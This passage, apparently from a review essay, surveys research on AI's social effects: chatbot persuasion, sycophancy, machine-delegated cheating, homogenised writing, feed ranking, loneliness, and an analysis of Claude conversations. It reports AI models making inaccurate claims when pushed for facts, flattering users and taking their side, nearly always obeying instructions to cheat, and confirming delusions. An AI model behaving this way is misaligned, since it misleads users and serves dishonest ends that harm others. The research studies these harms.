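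The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. An instruction to use plenty of facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling a model about the listener added less than half a point. Two techniques that political scientists had thought promising did worse than the plain instruction: recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's experiences. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who shares Dai's fear that machines will find hidden flaws in human judgement, because a reasonable person should respond to evidence.

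Less reassuringly, much of the evidence was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues confirmed that another model's ratings closely tracked those of professional fact-checkers, then had it check 466,769 claims. Overall, 81% were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell to 62%, from 78% with other instructions. The team estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those who opposed its position by 26.5. The chatbot would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

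The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior member of the team, suspects that a chatbot under pressure to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). A campaign manager who asks only for a persuasive chatbot may therefore get a dishonest one unintentionally. The dishonesty would be close to an accident, but if it happened in enough campaigns, the public would agree on fewer facts.

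In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring a message to its reader. But they found no clear gain from interaction either, whereas Hackenburg's team found a large one. One possible reason is that Americans hold firmer opinions on the controversial US issues Argyle's team studied than British people hold on many of the 707 topics.

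### Voters in three countries

Elections are a harder test, because most voters already have a view of the main candidates. Hause Lin and colleagues, in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, randomly assigned voters to chatbots that argued for one candidate or the other. About two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris's policies moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. These figures come from Waldron's account, issued by Cornell University. The news agency AFP, in The Star's *Studies* (2025), also reported that Trump's supporters moved by almost four points. The larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections.

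The shifts were much larger elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing side by about ten points before the 2025 national elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that Lin and colleagues also found shifts of ten points or more on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This is probably because Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years and had little left to learn, while few people in Massachusetts had thought much about the issue on the ballot. If so, AI persuasion will matter most in local contests and on new questions, including how to govern AI.

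A point on such a scale is not a percentage point of the vote. If 100 Trump supporters each move from 0 to 4, the average rises by four points, but all of them will still vote for Trump. The average rises by the same amount if four of them move from 0 to 100 and the rest stay at 0, but then Trump loses four votes. The Canadian and Polish teams also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day, and roughly one in ten switched.

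To get from there to an effect on a real election, one has to multiply the shift in each person by the part that lasts and by the share of voters who have such a conversation. Suppose that the shift is ten points, of which a third survives until polling day. If one opponent in fifty talks to the chatbot, the average opponent moves by

10 × 1/3 × 1/50 ≈ 0.07 points.

If half of them do, the average is about 1.7 points, which could decide a close election. The experiments measured the first number and give some idea of the second, since Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect persisted after a month. They provide no estimate of the third number. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a Nature Asia press release on the study, points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. They talked to it anyway because that was the task. In a real campaign, they could close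 the window or talk to a chatbot from the other side. An experiment that lasted eight weeks comes closer to these conditions.

### From opinions to petitions

Changing what people say they think may not change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to talk to a chatbot for about seven minutes. The chatbot argued for signing one of eight real petitions with some of them, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare, and discussed something neutral with the rest. To sign, people had to enter a name and email address on a separate website, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

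The conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. It also made people more willing to donate to the organisation behind it. Support for the petition rose by a modest 0.15 standard deviations in the second study (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary within a group).

Changes in attitude did not predict changes in behaviour. The first study tested 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, and those that most increased support for a petition were no better than the others at getting people to sign it (the correlation was 0.05). The second study compared eight strategies and found a similar result. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still produced many.

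A correlation across 15 conditions is imprecise. By the usual formula, the true figure could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider still. So Hackenburg and colleagues haven't shown that opinions and actions are unrelated. The results for factual argument are better evidence that the two have different causes, and the team found a plausible reason. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already did.

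In theories of unrest such as Granovetter's, a few people becoming readier to act can tip a crowd into a riot. A chatbot that makes sympathisers readier to act could have that effect, and an opinion poll would not detect it. But signing a petition takes about a minute, and petitioning is one of the peaceful ways a society settles its conflicts. Getting more people to sign may be good for stability, and nobody has shown that the same methods would get them to damage property.

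### Flattery and quarrels

A sycophantic chatbot can affect how people treat each other even without a political aim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is across 11 leading models and found that AI endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had ruled against the writer in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

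Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed the user's conduct, with one that disapproved of it. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right. The table shows the average ratings given by users of the sycophantic chatbot relative to those given by the other group.

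| Participants | What they did | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined themselves in a quarrel and read one reply, in a warm or a neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| 801 | The same, but some believed that a person had written the reply | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| 800 | Discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot, over eight turns | 25% higher | 10% lower |

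Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that a human had written the advice made a difference to these judgements. People also wrote letters to the other party in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better, trusted their source more, and said they were more likely to return to it. A company that stops its chatbot from flattering users may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. Structural accounts of risk describe this kind of competitive pressure.

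The effect shrinks as the situation becomes more realistic. In the live conversations, willingness to repair fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) explains that the conflicts were kept low-stakes to avoid distressing people. People may be harder to sway about a divorce than about a forgotten birthday, or easier, because they want so badly to hear that they were right.

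The experiments also lack a neutral comparison. Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. Without a group that talked to nobody, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. If most of it comes from criticism, an honest chatbot could leave people more willing to apologise than they would be on their own. The results therefore support both Dai's worry about advice that distorts moral judgement and the hope that an honest adviser could improve it.

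Even the largest of these effects falls short of value erosion. Someone who declines to apologise because a chatbot said she did nothing wrong may still believe that people who do wrong should apologise, and have only misjudged whether she did. That belief might weaken if most people came to think that the other side owed the apology in most quarrels. This would take years of repeated advice, and an experiment with a single conversation can't show whether the effects add up or whether people learn to discount a chatbot that always agrees with them.

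### Cheating through a machine

Delegating a task to a machine might weaken honesty too. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game that behavioural researchers have used hundreds of times. A participant rolls a die ten times in private and reports each result, earning that number of cents. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes earns 60. Behaviour in this game predicts some dishonesty outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares on public transport.

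In the first experiment, about 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest. The others had to delegate the reports to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% asked for honest reports when they had to write an explicit rule for each number, about half did when they picked a set of examples for the machine to learn from, and about 15% did when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and the half who did behaved almost identically to those who had to delegate in the first.

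Köbis and colleagues think that vague orders let people cheat without having to see themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say that a two should be reported as a six. But the dial may exaggerate the problem, because it had seven settings and the team counted only full accuracy as honest. A person who chose the middle without much thought therefore counted as a partial cheat. The pattern still held when the team changed the labels and when it analysed the numbers reported.

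The results were different when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as most people now do with AI. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human assistant and a machine, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines for more of it. About half of the human assistants refused to cheat fully when told to, even though they earned more by obeying. GPT-4 nearly always obeyed, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern. The team found a similar difference between humans and machines in a game about evading tax.

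Suppose ten managers in a company each order an assistant to falsify a report. With human assistants, about five of the reports would be false, and with these models nearly all ten would be. The managers would be no less honest and nobody's opinion of lying would have changed, but the company would have lost the people who used to refuse. The result is small-scale evidence for the argument that soldiers and officials restrain their superiors partly by having consciences, and that automating their jobs removes this restraint.

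Engineers can restore some of the lost honest refusals. Köbis and colleagues tried several kinds of warning, and the most effective was a strongly worded ban on the specific form of cheating, placed in the user's own message. It is also the least practical, because somebody has to foresee each form of cheating and the user who writes the message is the one who wants to cheat. Training models to refuse would be more practical, and later models may refuse more reliably than the four in the study. Much of this harm could then count as an accident that better engineering would prevent, even though the loss of honest refusals looks like a social change.

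### Whether AI makes people more alike

Persuasion and flattery could make people's views diverge. Researchers who study writing mostly look for the opposite, homogenisation. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines it as a fall in the diversity of what different users produce, and notes that it can appear in their claims, themes, examples, storylines or phrasing.

Several controlled studies have found that people's work becomes more alike when they use a language model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) reviews this research and describes work by Padmakumar and He, who found that argumentative essays by different writers became less diverse when the writers used a model trained to follow instructions. When Doshi and Hauser gave story writers access to ideas from a model, the individual stories improved but became more like one another. Anderson and colleagues found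 that people who brainstormed with a model felt more productive, while the group's ideas converged.

The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study had good reason to accept the help, and someone who reads just one story also benefits. Only someone who reads many of the stories loses anything. This loss is hard to prevent because a writer who turns down the ideas bears the full disadvantage of refusing but adds very little variety.

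Some of the convergence is towards a particular style or set of opinions. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 Indians and Americans write about topics such as food and festivals, with and without AI suggestions, and the suggestions moved the Indians towards Western styles of writing. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing* (2026) cites this result and evidence that AI help can steer writers towards opinions favoured in the model's output. When everyone is moved towards the same style or opinions, the people whose habits differ most from the model's output have the most to lose. Such a shift is closer to value erosion than a general fall in variety would be, although an Indian writer might endorse it if she were writing for American customers.

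Whether AI makes writing more uniform depends partly on how people use it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking* (2026) compared 6,875 essays on six structural features. AI raised the quality of the essays and made them more alike on some features, but it increased the variety in how many perspectives they took and in how they moved between abstract and concrete points. The same model could reduce or increase variety in depth of argument, depending on how specific its instructions were. The study did not cover students who work through a draft with a chatbot over several exchanges, and they might have more influence on the result.

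The measurements are open to question. A common method converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how closely the vectors point in the same direction. According to its title, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) finds that this score reflects text length before it reflects uniformity. If AI help makes essays similar in length, the score could rise even though the essays argue for different things.

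People can write similar essays without sharing convictions, just as solicitors write much the same letters and vote for different parties. The experiments establish that AI can narrow the range of what people produce in one sitting, but not that it narrows their views afterwards. An experiment in which everyone uses the same model also can't show whether groups that use different models would become less alike.

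### Conspiracy theories and common ground

AI persuasion can also restore agreement about facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand, about 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three exchanges. Confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. It lasted better than the shifts in political opinion, possibly because people who have seen a factual claim refuted have less reason to believe it again.

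A follow-up experiment in the journal *PNAS Nexus* tested whether people were simply deferring to a machine. Waldron reports that the chatbot's arguments also reduced belief in conspiracy theories when people thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that the arguments themselves changed people's minds, which fits the finding that information is what persuades.

It also means the method can work with falsehoods. Someone debunking a false theory has true facts on his side and is less likely to run out of them. But in the British experiments, the model told to invent facts was not significantly less persuasive than the same model told to use real ones. Whether such conversations bring a public closer to the facts therefore depends on who runs the chatbots and who agrees to talk to them. The Americans in Costello's experiment had agreed to take part in a study, but a committed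 believer who thinks AI companies are part of the plot might refuse.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 British participants. Members of a small group each wrote their view on a divisive public question. The system drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group could accept, the members criticised the draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

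The human mediators were ordinary participants, so a trained professional might have done better. But professionals are scarce, and software could serve thousands of groups at once. The participants also had little reason to suspect the mediator of taking sides, whereas people would suspect this from the start if a government used an AI mediator to settle a dispute over policing.

This result is in some tension with the worry about uniformity, because the mediator works much like the single system that led the simulated population in Qiu and colleagues' model to a false belief. Tessler's groups had a protection that the simulated population lacked, because their members knew that the statement summarised their own views and could object to it before it became final.

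## Experiments lasting weeks in ordinary use of AI and social media

To learn how often persuasive conversations happen outside survey experiments and whether their effects build up, researchers have to follow people for weeks while they use AI for their own purposes. Social scientists call a randomised study of this kind a field experiment.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited users by emailing nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The chatbot could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, and people could import their preferences from the AI they already used. After about four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the main experiment. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them had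 a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two.

The other 1,738 people used the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, much like those in a survey experiment, while everyone else chatted about autumn. The table shows how far each kind of persuasion moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for. The yes-or-no question was whether they supported a payment of $1,500 a month, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

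| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift on the yes-or-no question, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The hidden campaign's effect on attitudes was barely statistically significant, and its effect on the yes-or-no question was not significant. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

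One reason for the gap is that many people never came across the argument. Velez and colleagues had expected basic income to come up with nearly everyone in the treated group, but after five weeks it had come up with only a third. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had been in at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. The team estimates that reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks without these changes. Basic income also had unusually many chances to come up, since economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

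Low exposure explains only part of the gap, though. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, the average effect on each of them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to help either. People whose earlier chats suggested many openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark may simply be too weak. The sentences about basic income came to about 54 words in a typical hidden attempt and 212 in an open one.

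The timing also favoured the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas some people had last heard the hidden argument weeks before. Among those with an opening for that argument in the previous 24 hours, the hidden campaign's effect was about 0.10, although they were not a random selection. The team had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the hidden campaign's first effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect lasted. If it faded as in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, where about 40% remained after a month, roughly 0.14 would be left, which is four times the hidden campaign's overall effect instead of ten.

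A side experiment on the same platform shows this kind of fading. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which told some of them that social media was good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations during the test and 0.10 three weeks later. After about nine weeks the difference was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

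### How much reassurance the result gives

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies. Their study provides the best available evidence on persuasion by a company that secretly changes its chatbot's instructions. Parts of the design should have made persuasion easier than in real life. The study tested views on basic income, which few Americans hold firmly, and the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and nudged them towards economics.

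Other parts of the experiment's design made persuasion harder. The chatbot could raise the subject only briefly, nobody had trained it to be persuasive, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive material. A company could push a view much harder, as xAI's chatbot Grok seemed to do in May 2025 when it brought up South African politics in unrelated conversations, but then users would notice. Some participants noticed even the restrained version, and those who had it were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the others did, but they were being paid to send them.

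The experiment also covered only one issue. A company could tilt its answers slightly to the left or right on hundreds of issues, and nobody has tested whether the shifts would add up. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect a broad tilt more easily because it would appear in many answers.

Even a small shift could matter if it reached enough people. In a referendum with ten million voters who all used such a chatbot, a one-point shift would turn 100,000 noes into yeses and change the margin by 200,000. If only one voter in five used it, the margin would change by 40,000, which would still decide a close vote. But the uncertainty grows too. With all ten million using the chatbot, the experiment's range runs from 160,000 yeses lost to 370,000 gained. The calculation assumes that one company reaches all these voters and wants them to vote the same way. Rival chatbots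 that leaned in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

### Systems that rank social media feeds

A chatbot has few chances to influence its users' views because they usually choose the subject, whereas on social media, software chooses most of what people see. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, explain that ranking systems mainly pick the posts they predict will get views, clicks and watch time. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* describes them as AI systems whose primary goal is to increase users' attention. Billions of people use the platforms that run them, so feed ranking is the most widely deployed kind of AI that researchers have tested for political effects.

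In the first large tests, during the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. This changed the political content people saw but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or their hostility to the other party.

Later experiments targeted particular kinds of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, then moved them down some people's feeds and up others'. It removed no posts, and a team member quoted by Northeastern University said users couldn't notice the reordering. After a week of altered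 feeds, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0-to-100 scale, and people who saw more felt about two degrees colder.

The team's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts on X than its control group. Hiding nearly all of these posts for a week therefore gained two degrees, and hiding the rest could hardly add much. The changes also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but the team found no difference in their emotions afterwards.

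Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test, with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the same election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, three of them chosen in a competition among researchers. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. That gap has been widening by about 0.6 degrees a year, so Stray and colleagues equate the effect to reversing two and a half years of polarisation.

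That sounds like a lot for an effect slightly smaller, in standard deviations, than the one Velez and colleagues call modest. Stray and colleagues agree that the effect is small but argue that it would scale, because a platform can apply a new ranking to every user and keep it indefinitely. They were able to alter feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. They also expect that politicians and journalists would post less divisively if the ranking stopped rewarding it. These are reasonable grounds to expect a larger effect, but only a platform could test them fully.

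The alternatives had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, which is closer to social instability than dislike of the other party is. They did raise people's trust in others by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The commercial cost was small. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, and they reported slightly worse experiences overall. If less divisive feeds cost platforms this little, competition for attention may not force them to keep divisive ones, and their engineers could prevent part of the harm.

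### When switching off doesn't reverse switching on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking algorithm X used in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or a chronological one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Switching to the ranked feed moved previous users of the chronological feed 0.12 standard deviations to the right in their views on policy and current events. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. Hostility between parties didn't change.

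Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservative activists, and users who were new to it began to follow some of them. People who leave the ranked feed still follow the accounts they found through it, so they still see many of the same posts. This could also explain why the experiments with Meta found no such effect, since they only switched the ranking off. But only about a quarter of the users had been on the time-ordered feed. They had to choose that feed themselves, so they may differ from other users in ways that make them easier to influence.

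In a rough comparison, X's ranking moved opinions more than three times as far as the hidden chatbot did, over about the same number of weeks. Greater exposure probably explains much of the difference. Participants in Piccardi's experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day, about a third of them political, while the chatbot argued its side in an average of 1.2 conversations per person over eight weeks. AI that selects what people read may therefore have more political influence now than AI that talks to them, though this could change if people began to get most of their news from chatbots.

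A feed can also come to conflict with its users' values without anyone intending it. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* finds that X's ranking amplifies posts that conflict with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. This may be because Democrats reply to such posts to argue with them, and the system treats the replies as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts. The paper leaves testing this explanation to future experiments.

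Much less is known about how TikTok's feed affects people, who have less control there over what they see. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 tests with fake accounts and found that accounts set up with Republican content received systematically different political recommendations from those set up with Democratic content. Because the accounts were fake, the tests couldn't measure how the recommendations affected viewers.

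### Chatbots, loneliness and asking for help

Most use of AI has nothing to do with politics. Sahoo feared that machines would replace the people with whom we practise getting along, and two experiments have tested whether chatbots affect how much people see each other.

The earlier experiment was a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. In the best-known result, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the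 explanation may be that lonely people talk to a chatbot more. Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group that used no chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

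Randomisation does support comparisons between the types of chatbot. The clearest result is that people spent about 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. For the same amount of daily use, people using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text, though these advantages faded among heavy users. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those free to choose their own. Holding use equal weakens these comparisons, because the voice itself led people to talk for longer. Someone who types to a chatbot for ten minutes a day is probably a keener user than someone who talks to an expressive one for the same time.

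In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services and checked for messages sent to ChatGPT from other devices. Of the participants, 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so most were not looking for a companion.

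Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The fourteen-day group also had more contact with people in person (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (0.10), and worked about as much as before. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The groups did not differ detectably in mood or broader psychological well-being at either point.

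These results are less certain than those on persuasion. Everyone knew whether they had given up AI, and people who expect to become more sociable may report that they have. Those who gave it up for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the others, and some may have spent the money on going out. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the fourteen-day group dropped out before the final survey of the main experiment. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this, their estimates for the end of the two weeks were similar. Only 442 people answered the later survey, so the finding that the effect lasted is more doubtful.

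If the effect is real, people may see less of each other because they no longer need each other for small things. When Zhao and colleagues asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned turning to other people for things they would normally have got from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes, and others worked through ideas with colleagues. Such small requests give people a reason to talk and a favour to return. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning her sister saves time without deciding to see less of her, but both of them lose a conversation. The experiment didn't measure the effect on the people who would have been asked. About 42% of the answers, however, described little or no change.

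Less contact is only the first step in Sahoo's theory. The experiment didn't test whether people became worse at compromising or less willing to apologise. People began to seek each other out again within two weeks of losing AI, which is evidence against lasting damage. But these were adults, most of whom had learned to ask other people for help long before ChatGPT existed. Children who grow up with AI may not have that habit to return to.

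## Observed data on conversations, elections, jobs and unrest

Experiments can establish that AI causes something, but only for the people, weeks and questions that researchers choose. Observed data, which researchers collect without assigning people to groups, can cover a million conversations or a whole country's payrolls, but they seldom show what caused the patterns in them. For example, if companies hire fewer graduates after buying AI tools, the tools may be doing the graduates' work. The companies may instead be short of money, and so eager both to spend less on wages and to try any tool that might save money. Their payroll records would look the same in either case.

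Researchers usually try to isolate the effects of AI by comparing people or places that differ in their use of it but are otherwise alike, and these are hard to find. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But countries where AI is common also tend to be richer and have older populations, so a difference in trust or unemployment between high-use and low-use countries would be weak evidence of AI's effects.

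### Conversations that could distort judgement

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain, who worked at Anthropic, and their colleagues looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest when she doesn't really see it that way. Or, short of time, she might let it draft a public comment that doesn't express her position.

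The team used language models to sort the conversations, which protected users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. For beliefs, "moderate" includes endorsing a questionable belief, and "severe" includes confirming a delusion. For value judgements, a user who regularly asks the chatbot to rule on right and wrong ("tell me if I'm a good person") counts as moderate, and one who systematically hands over moral judgement counts as severe. For actions, a user who outsources many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe.

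These ratings measure only the potential for distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or does next. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the power of a doctor, who controls what a patient knows and can obtain but may use that power entirely in the patient's interest.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. They made up less than 1% of conversations on software, which was the subject of some 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

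If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, a rate of 0.076% means 76,000 severe cases daily. That rate is uncertain. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but two people picking at random from four levels would be that close 62.5% of the time. Rare categories are especially sensitive to error. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as severe cases of distorted belief, and if it wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those cases would be false alarms. The category also includes replies in which the chatbot made up information, which is closer to an ordinary malfunction than to an erosion of anyone's judgement. The team found that such replies were rare and that flattery was the most common problem. Typically, a user looked for confirmation of a belief, the chatbot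 supplied it, and the user built further on the answer.

In 0.048% of the transcripts, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Most of these users still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. Many had sent a message it drafted to a partner or relative and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". This regret is unusually direct evidence that people didn't endorse an outcome on reflection, which is part of the definition of value erosion. But they regretted particular messages, and nothing suggests that they had lost a value. The team found no conversation in the December sample in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably been distorted. Such cases would be hard to detect, because the team saw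 each conversation in isolation and people whose values have shifted may never notice.

The December data cover only one week, so the team studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though they stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, which a new model alone wouldn't explain. People also began to discuss sensitive subjects more often, but that can't fully explain the rise either, because the rate rose within those subjects too.

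Different people, or people with different complaints, may also have begun to leave ratings. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 50 worrying ones and 400 in which users complain about simple errors. If better models reduce the complaints to 150, 750 rated conversations remain, and the worrying share rises from 5% to 6.7% although the number of worrying conversations is still 50. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right.

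Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Cheng and colleagues had found the same preference for flattery in their experiments, so it evidently also exists outside the laboratory. Approval was also above average where users had come to believe something false, but well below average where the transcript showed that their actions or value judgements had been distorted. Users seem to approve of harmful conversations unless they notice the harm.

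A company that trained its models directly on these ratings would therefore encourage the behaviour. Most companies train partly on a "preference model", a separate model that predicts which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's on 360 artificial conversations written to prompt a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the replies that the preference model rated highest did not much change how common this behaviour was. The engineers had trained the preference model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, which may have offset users' taste for flattery without correcting the problem.

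The study has no comparison group, so it can't show what these users would have done without Claude. Someone convinced that his neighbours are spying on him might have found people to agree with him on an internet forum, or a friend might have talked him out of it.

### AI-made deception in elections

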